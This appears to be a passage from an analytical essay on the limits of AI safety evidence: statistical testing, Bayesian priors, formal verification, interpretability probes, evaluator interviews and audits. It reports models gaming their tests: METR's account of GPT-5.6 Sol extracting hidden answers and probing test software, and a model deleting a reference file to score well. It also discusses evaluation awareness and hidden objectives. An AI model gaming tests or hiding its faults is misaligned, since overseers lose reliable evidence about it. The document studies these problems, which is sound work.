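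More common events would take much less driving to assess. Cars with perfect records could demonstrate acceptable injury and crash rates within a few million miles. Testing therefore gives firmer assurance about frequent, minor failures than about the rare, terrible ones that most worry the public.

### How much can prior evidence save?

Few engineers would release a system on road tests alone, and they usually know a good deal about it before those tests begin. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, showed how to use this knowledge in an assessment without overstating it. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the assessor starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates these probabilities as results come in. Assessors rarely know enough to set all the starting probabilities, and when failures are rare, the ones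 they make up can largely determine the result.

Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for less. The assessor states one belief that they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some engineering goal. The method then searches all the starting distributions that fit this belief and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion. When the tests produce no failures, their theorem leads to an approximate formula for the number of tests:

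$$n \approx \frac{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{c}{1-c}\cdot\dfrac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{p - \epsilon}$$

Here $p$ is the failure rate the assessor wants to stay below, $c$ is the confidence they want after testing, $\epsilon$ is the engineering goal, and $\theta$ is the confidence before testing that the system meets that goal.

For the fatality target, take 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. The formula gives 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million. For the refund agent, take 90% prior confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in a million. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 then takes about 83,000 clean tests instead of 300,000. (The two results mean somewhat different things. The classical one concerns how often a bad system would pass, whereas the Bayesian one is a probability that this system is good.)

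The saving depends almost entirely on $\theta$. If the retailer starts with 50% confidence, it needs about 327,000 tests and saves nothing. If it starts with 95%, it needs no tests, because it already believes what the tests were meant to show. The retailer's case therefore depends on the grounds for its prior belief more than on the test record. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on how similar systems have performed in long use, on simulation, and on verification of simple safety mechanisms that don't rely on machine learning.

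Littlewood and Strigini had anticipated this reply and doubted that it would help much. A company that had used the same method on $n$ earlier products, all successful, and knew nothing else could expect the next one to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. It would need eight such products to reach 90%. A product counts as a success only if it met the extreme target, which could be known only after very long use. The products would also have to be alike, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to measure how alike two pieces of software are. The retailer has one agent, built on a model that the model's developer replaces every few months.

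I think the Bayesian reply succeeds for systems with a simple, separately checked safety mechanism and a long family history. It helps much less with a new general-purpose model. Zhao and colleagues themselves accept that some reliability targets will stay out of practical reach. Littlewood and Strigini complained in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. They had set none, because what assessors can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

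### Someone has to mark the tests

The zero-failure formula assumes that the tester can tell a failure from a success. If a person takes two minutes to read each transcript, marking 300,000 chats takes 10,000 hours, or more than five years of one employee's work. The retailer will probably have another AI model do it. If that model misses 10% of forbidden refunds at random, the retailer can compensate by running about 333,000 tests, but no number of tests will reveal a kind of forbidden refund that the model always misses. Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this problem in 2011, observing that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible and had shifted the doubt to the equipment that runs and marks them.

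In June 2026, a prominent capability estimate depended almost entirely on how the tests were scored. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another it submitted intermediate work containing exploits meant to reveal information about the hidden tests.

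| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

None of these scoring methods is obviously right. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability and counting it as a success may overstate it. Discarding such runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The suite already had few long tasks, and METR (2026) had reported in January that 31 of the 228 were eight hours or longer. The resulting interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years.

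METR called none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.) The time-horizon tests therefore did not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. But the same runs left little doubt that Sol can find and exploit weaknesses in the software that tests it.

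### When real use differs from the tests

A clean test record supports a claim about the situations the testers sampled. Suppose the refund agent makes no mistakes in chats about clothes but wrongly pays a refund in 1 of every 50 chats about furniture. If furniture makes up 1% of chats, the overall error rate is 1 in 5,000. If a winter sale raises that share to 20%, the rate becomes 1 in 250 with no change to the agent. If the test scripts include no chats about furniture, the agent will pass every time.

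Repetition causes a subtler version of this problem. The engineers may have produced their 3,000 chats by writing 30 scripts and having software reword each one 100 times. If the agent's success depends mainly on the script rather than the wording, the test is closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000. If 30 trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is almost 1 in 10.

How a tester accesses a model can affect the results. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two tests of bias and safety to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant. They asked each question through the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface that evaluators normally use, with web search on and off, three times in each condition. Turning on search lowered accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. In up to 21% of cases, the model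 answered the same question inconsistently across the three runs. The gap between the website and the programming interface was smaller, around 2 or 3 points. Differences of this size may not matter to someone comparing average scores, but they are far larger than a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

The gap is probably wider when evaluators ask a model to describe what it would do. In many safety tests, they present a short scenario, such as an AI system discovering an email about its own replacement, and ask the model whether it would secretly copy itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answer is poor evidence of how an agent built on the same model would behave. In use, the agent would meet the email among lunch plans, policy documents and file listings, would have to notice for itself that the email mattered, and could act through tools. They concede that the evidence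 is preliminary and the question open. Even so, the retailer should worry if the model's developer offers it scores from such tests as evidence about an agent that can send money.

The formula treats chats as a random sample, but a fraudster deliberately writes messages to make the system fail. A phrase that triggers a forbidden refund might come up by chance once in ten million chats, but a thousand times a day after somebody posts it on a forum. The retailer can try a specified attack many times, with variations, and then say whether the agent withstood it. The claim that no attack works is an absence claim that also covers attacks the retailer hasn't thought of.

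**Testers may not draw out the model's full ability.** If a team attempts a dangerous task 300 times without success, it can conclude with 95% confidence that its method succeeds less than 1% of the time. Another team may do better with different prompts, better tools or extra training of the model. Trying to draw out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and any claim that a capability is absent is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. For Sol, METR received the raw text of the model's reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer of the usual refusals. Such access makes a failed attempt more informative, but the result still shows only that these testers couldn't get the model to do the task with the tools and time they had.

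**Models that can tell a test from real use.** A model that can recognise when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, can behave differently in tests than in real use, even when the tests look realistic to a human. For example, an agent might misuse the payment tool in 1 of every 1,000 real chats but recognise 90% of the test chats and behave well in those. It would then misuse the tool in 1 test in 10,000 and have a 74% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure, compared with 5% for an agent with the same fault that couldn't recognise tests. If the agent recognised every test, it would always pass, as a faultless agent would, so a clean record would give no evidence about whether the fault exists, however many tests of the same kind were run.

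Some evidence suggests that this is not just hypothetical. METR observed Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models from several developers distinguished tests from deployment. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave worse outside it, and nobody has a good estimate of how often models do. But the possibility makes good results hard to interpret, because fewer incidents could mean either that a model is safer or that its problems are better hidden. METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR said it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

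**Systems that change after the tests.** The retailer's 3,000 clean chats still provide some evidence after the developer replaces the model, provided the two versions are similar. Zhao and colleagues offer a way to carry partial confidence from one version to the next, but an assessor must still justify a belief about how the two versions' failure rates are related. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), each new software version of a self-driving car needs at least some road testing of its own.

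Agents can also change without an update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions that agents weaken. One is that the system in use is still the one that was tested. An agent that keeps a memory of past work, or that chooses its own sources and tools, may behave differently next week even though nobody has declared a change. If the refund agent remembers earlier chats with each customer, its behaviour in March will depend partly on what customers told it in February.

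Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't support broad claims about a whole agentic system but may be able to support narrower ones as better methods mature. Developers could limit an agent's tasks, enforce certain rules while it runs, and measure how much its behaviour varies between runs. They would also have to keep testing after release and set a period for which their evidence is valid. The review concerns military command, where an enemy may feed the system false information, so some of its warnings apply less strongly to an online shop, though its point about memory applies equally.

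### What a proof proves

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as a formal model describes it, meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. The retailer's engineers could specify that the payment software sends no payment above £200 unless a staff member has approved it, then prove that the code obeys this rule whatever request the language model sends. The proof would establish this more firmly than 300,000 tests, which only sample the software's behaviour, and the engineers wouldn't have to understand the language model.

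The proof would also hold while the agent sent £300 as two payments of £150. The retailer's policy was about refunds, but its engineers wrote a rule about payments. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call such a discrepancy between what people intend and what they specify a semantic gap. Their main example is an automatic emergency brake. If $S$ is the set of situations that engineers have identified as safe, and $EB$ is what the brake does, the engineers would like to prove that

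$$EB(S) \subseteq S$$

In words, whenever the brake acts in one of these situations, the resulting situation is also one of them. The proof does not cover situations that the engineers left out of $S$ or described wrongly. Rueß and Burton argue that nobody can list in advance every relevant situation for a car on open roads.

Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on proofs. First, people and proof software make mistakes, although better tools can reduce them. Second, a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from that description however good the tools are. In 1993 they thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no such problem yet. By 2011 they found that the methods had improved but nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved"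 property turned out to be false. Without such data, an assessor has trouble deciding how much confidence a proof deserves, even if it usually deserves a great deal.

The language model in the refund agent is harder to verify. Nobody has a formal specification for "this customer is owed a refund", because the answer may depend on what "arrived damaged" means in a particular message and on whether the customer is telling the truth. Researchers can prove some narrow properties of neural networks, such as that small changes to an input won't alter how a network classifies it, but not that a large language model applies a refund policy correctly. Zhao and colleagues found a similar limit in self-driving cars. Despite intense research, engineers could not prove the machine-learning core correct, though they could often verify a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop.

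This favours designs that enforce the important limits outside the model. Suppose the engineers rewrite their rule so that no chat can lead to more than £200 in total refunds without approval, and prove that the software obeys it. Together with the 3,000 clean tests, this proof supports a limit on losses. If at most 50 chats a day end in a forbidden refund, the loss on refunds that no staff member approved is at most £10,000 a day. The figure of 50 still depends on the test chats resembling real ones, and the proof does not cover large refunds that staff approve without reading them.

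### Looking inside the model

Two models that behave identically in every test may still differ internally, and evidence about their internals could reveal differences that more behavioural tests cannot. Some of this evidence is already available as text, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who reads it may find a plan to cheat that the answer doesn't show. The written reasoning is useful only while it reflects what the model is doing, and a model punished for what it writes there may learn to write something that looks more innocent. For this reason, METR credits OpenAI with not training Sol against its written reasoning.

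Evaluators can also examine the numbers that pass through the model's layers as it runs. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. Researchers collect them from responses they know to be honest and from others they know to be deceptive, and training gives each number a weight so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Seth and Sankarapu report a study in which such probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

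Those figures are impressive, but even a 1% false positive rate produces mostly false alarms when deception is rare. If 100 in a million responses were deceptive, a probe that catches 97% of them would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so roughly 99% of its alarms would be false. The probe would still narrow the search a hundredfold, but an evaluator would have to investigate the flagged responses by other means to confirm any deception.

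Seth and Sankarapu also describe a blind exercise in which one team trained a hidden objective into a model and other teams tried to discover it. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team that had no access to the training data. This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether examining internals can reveal a hidden objective, and the result is encouraging. But because the objective was planted deliberately, the exercise can't show how often the tools would miss one that arose by accident during training.

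The probes have the same weakness. To measure how many deceptive responses a probe catches, researchers need known examples of deception, which they usually get by instructing or training a model to deceive. Deception that a model developed by itself might look different inside the model, so a probe could score 99% in the laboratory and still miss it. Other methods have problems too. A network can store more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several concepts, and one popular technique for separating them has done worse than simple probes at practical tasks.

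Researchers disagree about how far to rely on this evidence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young wrote in March 2026 that practically all useful safety assessments are still behavioural, because nobody understands models' internals well enough to judge safety rigorously from them. Seth and Sankarapu are more hopeful, but they also say that these methods can't yet replace behavioural testing. They consider internal evidence necessary for showing that a model has no hidden objective, but they don't claim it is sufficient. When a good probe finds no sign of deception, an assessor should be less suspicious of the particular kinds of deception that researchers trained and tested the probe on. But running a probe requires access to the model's internals, which most outside assessors don't currently have.

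## What do the people who build and evaluate general-purpose models say?

In four interview studies since 2024, with 48 interviews in total, people who build and test general-purpose models largely agreed that evaluations reveal useful facts about a model but can't show that it is safe. Some of their reasons are technical, and others concern working conditions, such as how long testers get with a model and how much a company chooses to publish.

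### Useful, but no proof of safety

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 people from model companies, outside evaluation firms, universities and civil society, held between January and April 2024. The researchers wanted to know how evaluation differs from other kinds of scrutiny, what its limits are and how governments could use it.

At least six of the 16 had trouble working out what a test result meant for real use, whether the test concerned biological weapons or bias. One academic who develops evaluations thought that anyone deploying a model in a high-stakes setting should test it there unless an existing evaluation predicts how it will behave, and added that "there often isn't" one. On this view, the retailer with the refund agent has to run its own tests rather than rely on the model developer's.

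A second academic doubted that regulators could base enforcement on tests at all, saying "People doing evaluations don't even know what evaluations are". Two interviewees, including the first academic, thought better tests were possible, but only once researchers understand much more about how these models work and how test results relate to later effects. The interviewees also disagreed on basic terms. Two called evaluation a part of auditing, and two others said the reverse.

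Many of them also thought a safety test needs a purpose. Some said it made no sense to evaluate a model without a use in mind, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything people will do with it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that evaluations alone can't determine safety and need support from incident reporting, codes of practice and monitoring after release. Its interviewees reported that evaluation results did not always change what companies did or whether they released a model. The Institute ranked three ways governments could use evaluations, from most to least workable: exploring what risks exist, investigating a particular model or company, and requiring a test before a model goes on sale, which is probably the use the public would most want.

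These interviews took place before the EU's duties on general-purpose models applied and before California passed SB 53, so some of the complaints are now out of date. The Institute objected that evaluation was voluntary. Article 55 now requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, although developers can still largely choose which tests to run. The complaint about release decisions may also be out of date, but the three later studies focused more on reporting than on release, so they can't show whether test results stop more releases than they did in 2024.

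Other complaints have lasted. Interviewees in 2025 described giving outside evaluators access to models as voluntary, and interviewees in 2026 struggled to compare results from different sources. Test conditions still differ enough from real use to change scores, as Encarnación and colleagues found when they switched web search on and off.

### Time, access and reputation

Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, interviewed ten people for half an hour each and left two out of the analysis because they had spoken off the record. Four of the remaining eight worked for outside evaluators, one developed evaluations at a large AI company and one made policy in government. The interviewers asked what would make them doubt an evaluation, and asked people who manage evaluations how easily they could mislead others about the results if they wanted to.

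Three interviewees said that people mostly judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and by impressions of their work. That may work well enough in a small field where specialists read one another's reports, but it doesn't help the retailer, which has no such impressions. It also disadvantages new evaluators, who need access to models to produce the published work that would earn them a reputation. Developers decide who gets access, and the Ada Lovelace Institute had already found that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company got little.

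Time was the other main worry. Three interviewees described a conflict between the time a good evaluation takes and the company's wish to release quickly, and four would welcome guidance on timing before the work starts. Suppose a developer gives outside testers ten working days and supplies a new version of the model on day seven. The testers can repeat six days of work in the four that remain, or report results that partly concern a version the developer won't release. A reader who sees only the final scores can't tell which they chose.

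The interviewee from the AI company said that resources, including time, are hard to measure when the work is chaotic. This person also said that evaluators often don't report how they were selected and trained, because they are short of time or think the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work. Two other interviewees said that policymakers, who have little time and often little technical background, read the reports only at a high level.

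Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators attach a structured record, an audit card, to their reports. Developers could also build the same information into their model cards. An audit card has six parts:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background;
- what they examined, and what would make the findings obsolete;
- how they examined it and how to read the scores;
- what access, time and computing power they had;
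- how the developer chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest;
- who reviewed the work and how readers can send corrections.

Auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout the card. The part on obsolescence would give a finding something close to a validity period. On the refund agent's card, auditors might state that the results lapse if the developer trains the model further or the retailer adds a new product line.

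The team scored 20 reports from October 2023 to February 2025 to see how much of this information evaluators already disclose, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators examined and 1.15 for how, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection, pay and conflicts of interest. None gave criteria for when its findings would become obsolete. The scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so evaluators get full marks for review if they disclose that nobody reviewed their report and explain why.

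Reporting may have improved since then. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the text and described the access METR had received. Most of the 20 reports lacked this kind of information. But this is a single post by a careful evaluator, so it doesn't establish a trend.

### What developers leave untested or unpublished

The *Audit Cards* interviewees mostly knew evaluation from outside the organizations that develop models. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked developers why they run some evaluations and not others. In September 2025 they held ten interviews of 45 to 90 minutes with people from for-profit and non-profit developers who had helped build, evaluate or govern models. They also scored 186 reports that developers had published with new models. The scores ran from 0 (no mention) to 3 (a detailed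 account) on each of seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that the company gave bias reasonable consideration but played it down in the current political climate. On energy and emissions, another said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Others said that many of these subjects have no good evaluation methods, that designing one takes a lot of time, and that a non-profit may have nobody to do it.

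These explanations call for different remedies, since a better method won't persuade a company that wants to keep quiet. Past reports help distinguish them. Developers' reporting on environmental costs averaged 2.25 out of 3 for models released in the third quarter of 2022, but only 0.18 three years later. The earlier average covers just four models, and the mix of companies changes from quarter to quarter, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Developers evidently knew how to report these costs in 2022, so a lack of method can't explain the fall. A lack of method better explains the sparse reporting on data and moderation labour, which only about 8% of the release reports covered.

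Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, such as hate speech. Interviewees thought this was partly because such content is easier to define and measure than other social impacts, and partly because a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses its maker.

Outside evaluators reported these subjects in far more detail, scoring 2.64 on average compared with 0.77 for developers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers because the researchers found outside evaluations by searching for work on each subject, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every subject it left out. Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they can't investigate everything, since only the developer knows whom it hired to label the data and what it paid them.

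A missing evaluation is hard to interpret. If a release report doesn't mention bias, the developer may have tested for it and found nothing, found something and not reported it, or never tested. The scores can't distinguish these cases because they measure only what developers published. The scores also exclude tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Laws and public attention now push developers to test for those, so companies probably take them more seriously than the social subjects, according to the first interviewee.

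### What a reader needs besides the score

A published score can be nearly useless to someone who has to act on it. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues report interviews, held between February and April 2026, with people who run evaluations or rely on them. (The abstract gives the number as ten, but the participant list has 12.) Three of the 12 ran or led evaluations at government agencies, two others worked on policy and seven had technical jobs. The interviewers asked participants what they were trying to decide when they looked at results and which information was usually missing.

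Nearly all the technical evaluators and most of the policy participants wanted to know whether they could repeat a test. The policy participants all wanted to know who had reported a score. They also wanted enough plain-language documentation to understand the score, because the people they advise have little time to work out its meaning. Both groups worried about comparing scores from different set-ups.

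Suppose a developer advertises that its model scores 94% on a test of customer service, while a rival's model scores 91%. Before choosing the first model for its refund agent, the retailer would need to know whether the developers marked their own tests, whether both used the same questions and settings, and whether the test included customers who were trying to cheat. The three-point difference may mean nothing if one developer allowed its model five attempts at each question.

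An evaluation card combines a description of the test, a record of the run and basic facts about the model. Researchers can open a detailed view that lists the missing settings. Other readers get a summary, where the same gap appears as a note that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. The cards give no grade or pass mark.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues applied the format to 5,816 models and about 102,000 published results. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 180 pairings of a model and a test, both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders had recorded an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers had recorded none.

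In 98.2% of pairings, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. Reported scores for GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, so a buyer who required at least 90% would accept or reject the model depending on whose figure they used.

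Some of these gaps may be in the database rather than in the evaluations. The team's software gathers results from leaderboards and other collections, so it could miss settings that a developer published elsewhere. It also has to recognise when two names refer to the same test. In a check it got 77% of test names right, so some apparent disagreements may involve different tests. Another headline figure is that the typical test has only 10.7% of the desired documentation. That figure depends heavily on whether the database holds a detailed record for each test, and two-thirds of the tests have no such record. Among tests reported for GPT-5, those with a record averaged 93% of the desired documentation and the rest averaged 11%.

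The interviewees liked the cards, but the people interviewing them had made the cards. The four interview studies are also not fully independent of one another. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, co-wrote three of them, and the 2026 team found its interviewees through its own networks.

The team that designed evaluation cards deliberately left out whether a score is good enough, because the answer depends on the use and on local law. It also warns that developers may present a complete card as proof of a good evaluation, although a complete card can describe a poor test.

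### Agreeing on a threshold before the test

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, argue that people should decide what result would worry them before anyone runs the test. They work at Pattern Labs, a firm that designs evaluations, and present their criteria as a practitioners' perspective that still needs experimental validation. Most of their examples come from cybersecurity.

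Gekker and colleagues start with the decision to be made. In their main example, somebody has to decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system and fears that it could help software developers without hacking skills attack critical infrastructure. They then narrow the threat to developers who already work at such a site. These developers can program and know the site, so tests of programming or site knowledge would reveal little about the danger. The developers probably lack the skill to move from one computer to others across the network while running malicious code. Gekker and colleagues would therefore test that ability, and they set the threshold at code that achieves it and causes damage in 10% of attempts.

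A threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, correspond closely to the threat and be clear enough for experts to agree on whether a result crosses it. Experts may well disagree while they design the test, but disagreement does more harm after the results are known, presumably because everyone then knows which answer would permit the release.

Even with a clear threshold, testers need enough attempts to show that a model is below it. By the same arithmetic as for the refund agent's clean tests, they need 29 straight failures to claim, at 95% confidence, that the model's success rate is under 10%. Two successes in 40 attempts, a rate of 5%, would not support that claim, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would have two or fewer successes about 22% of the time.

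The test should be realistic, absent from the model's training data and of known difficulty, and it should record partial progress. A model that completes nine steps of an attack and fails at the tenth scores zero on a pass-or-fail test, but it could greatly help someone who can do the tenth step. Scoring can also overstate a model's ability. In one debugging task, the model had to reproduce the contents of a reference file. It deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and got a nearly perfect score.

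Gekker and colleagues recommend that the tests in a set overlap somewhat, so that one lucky success or unlucky failure doesn't decide the result. They concede that it is hard to know how many similar tasks a set needs before failure on all of them shows that a model lacks the ability.

### "No evidence of", "below threshold", "safe for this use"

Evaluators, developers and deployers face different decisions, and each has reason to word its conclusions differently. If the model fails the infrastructure test in all 40 runs, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 7%.

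| Wording | Who has most reason to use it | What the 40 failures support | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We found no evidence of this capability" | An outside evaluator with limited access | These testers failed to get it to work | Whether better testers would succeed |
| "The model is below our threshold" | A developer with a written release policy | The measured rate is under the agreed 10% | Whether 10% is the right limit |
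| "The system is safe for this use" | The company that deploys it | Very little | How it behaves at this site, with these staff and tools |

The interviewers asked more about evidence than phrasing, so the link between groups and phrases is only a tendency. Still, it fits how some of these people describe their work. The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, wrote in February 2024 that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". The Ada Lovelace Institute was similarly guarded, writing that tests of whether models help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons had found minimal added risk but were limited in scope.

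An evaluator can honestly report "no evidence of" a problem after three months of expert effort or after an afternoon. Readers can tell which only if the evaluator discloses the time, access and expertise behind the finding, which is the best argument for something like an audit card.

"Below threshold" is more useful for a decision, because a reader can compare the result with a rule set before the test. But the developer often writes that rule, as SB 53 allows. Successive releases of a model can also get steadily more dangerous while each stays below the threshold.

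Interviewees who thought safety depends on purpose would accept only a claim about a particular use. The retailer could claim, for example, that the system is "acceptable for refunds up to £50 in English-language chats, with staff checking a sample". The model's developer can't make this claim without knowing the refund policy.

### Release on partial evidence

Testing can't settle everything before release, so a developer has to choose how much to find out afterward. Gekker and colleagues point out that an overly strict test keeps useful systems from people who would benefit, and that people may stop trusting the tests and ignore a later warning that is real. An evaluation that misses a serious danger can lead to a much worse decision. The two mistakes may harm different people.

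Some problems also appear only when people use a system. The Ada Lovelace Institute found very few direct tests of whether people rely too much on a model's answers. Many of its interviewees wanted evaluators to keep studying models in use because nobody can predict all the uses.

Developers can widen access in stages to limit the damage while they learn. The retailer could send 1% of its 50,000 daily chats to the new agent and have staff check every decision. Six days would produce 3,000 real chats. If the agent pays a forbidden refund in 1 chat in 1,000, the trial has a 95% chance of revealing at least one, and the expected total of those refunds is £120. Real customers would also raise furniture complaints that the engineers forgot to script. Staff could repay customers whom the agent had wrongly refused. The retailer would probably learn more about failures like these from the trial than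 from another 3,000 scripted tests.

The retailer would learn almost nothing about rare disasters from the trial. A failure that occurs once in a million chats has a 0.3% chance of appearing in the trial, but at full volume the retailer should expect one every 20 days. The first customers also aren't a fair sample of attackers, since a patient fraudster may wait until the retailer raises the refund limit. A developer that fears its model could help someone make a biological weapon can't sensibly plan to learn from the first incident. It can reduce the danger by restricting early access to people it has vetted, but their good behaviour is poor evidence of how everyone else will behave.

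Staged access also depends on the company being able to withdraw the model. It can do this if it runs the model only on its own computers. If it publishes the weights, other people can keep their copies and train them further, which may remove the safeguards.

Even when a company can stop, somebody has to watch the system and act on what they see, and Partnership on AI found little demand for such monitoring. The Ada Lovelace Institute doubted that companies would always act on bad results on their own, and recommended giving regulators the power to block releases that appear unsafe. Customers can also object that they are harmed by some of the mistakes the company learns from, without having agreed to this. For refunds, telling customers about the trial and offering them a human instead would answer much of that objection, but a company can't make a similar offer to the possible victims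 of a cyberattack.

The case for release on partial evidence is therefore good when failures are frequent enough to notice and small enough to put right, but weak when a single failure could be catastrophic, even if the developer widens access gradually. Pattern Labs' advice about thresholds applies even when failures are frequent and small. The retailer could decide before the trial to expand only if it sees eight or fewer forbidden refunds in 3,000 chats, the most that would support its claim of fewer than 1 in 200 at 95% confidence. If it waits for the results, the manager who promised to have the agent running for the winter sale will help decide whether a count such as 12 is too many, and will have a reason to accept it.

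## What do independent auditors and assessors say they can vouch for?

Outside auditors who have described their work to researchers usually report whether a company followed a stated procedure, or what they measured on a certain date. They seldom vouch for what a system will do next, and many doubt that their work should be called auditing. A customer might trust an auditor's judgement of the refund agent more than the manager's, because the auditor has no winter sale to prepare for, but the auditor may promise less than the customer hopes.

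### Who counts as independent?

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, made the first broad survey of the field. They catalogued 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit of an AI system. At least 17 of those 56 did not place themselves in any of the three groups into which the researchers divide auditors:

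- first-party auditors, who work for the company whose system they examine;
- second-party auditors, who examine it under a contract with the company;
- third-party auditors, who have no contract with the company.

For the refund agent, these could be the retailer's own risk team, a consultancy it hires, and a journalist who poses as a customer.

Others define these terms differently. For Kim and colleagues, a third party is anyone outside the team that designs, builds and runs the system, which would include the hired consultancy. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN calls audit firms the second party and reserves "third party" for the accreditors who check them. He was speaking to an advocate of independent assurance for Fathom's 2026 article *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* Because usage varies, a retailer that advertises a "third-party audit" may have paid for the audit itself.

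### What auditors examine

Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez conducted the largest set of interviews with auditors for *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, published in December 2024. They spoke to 34 people from 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies and five audited their own systems.

Ten organisations did governance audits, which examine how a company develops and supervises its AI systems. Five did algorithmic audits, which examine the data, performance and results of particular systems. Four did both, and four sold testing software. A governance auditor at the retailer might ask who approves a higher refund limit and who reads complaints. An algorithmic auditor might submit matching refund requests under different names and compare the answers.

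Most auditors focused on identifying risks and, if the client shared its model and data, checking the model. Their most common test was for unequal results between groups of people. Some also improved the models. One described removing 20 inputs from a client's model, adjusting its settings and returning it with "far less disparate impact". An auditor who repairs a model and then reports on it is partly judging their own work. Many interviewees recognised that they were mixing auditing with consulting, and said they might not be doing "true" auditing.

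The auditors let the client choose the threshold when a fairer model would have been less accurate. An auditor working on these terms vouches for a measurement and leaves the client to decide whether the result is good enough.

One internal auditor in Canada planned to define fairness, measure it and declare of each system "this one's fair" or "that one's not fair", but he gave up after reading about fairness. One difficulty is that reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose 90% of refund requests from city customers are valid, and 80% of those from rural customers are. An agent that decides every request correctly will refuse rural customers twice as often. The agent is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but unfair if it means equal refusal rates. An auditor can measure both rates and still be unable to say which one matters.

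Almost every audit ended in a technical report, which hardly anyone outside the client read. When Schiff and colleagues asked auditors how they knew an audit had succeeded, many had no specific measure, and some had never considered the question. They mentioned finishing the report, delivering what the contract promised and, above all, seeing the client act on their recommendations. These are sensible signs that an audit was useful, but all of them can be present even when the auditor has missed a serious fault.

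### Following a procedure and behaving well

Two audits of hiring software described by Costanza-Chock and colleagues show how much audits can differ in what they examine. The company pymetrics, which screens job candidates, hired researchers who examined its code and ran it on deliberately biased data, so they could say how the software had behaved on that data. HireVue, which sells a similar service, hired the audit firm ORCAA, which studied documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. This method was better suited to finding out how HireVue had designed its product and what worried people about it.

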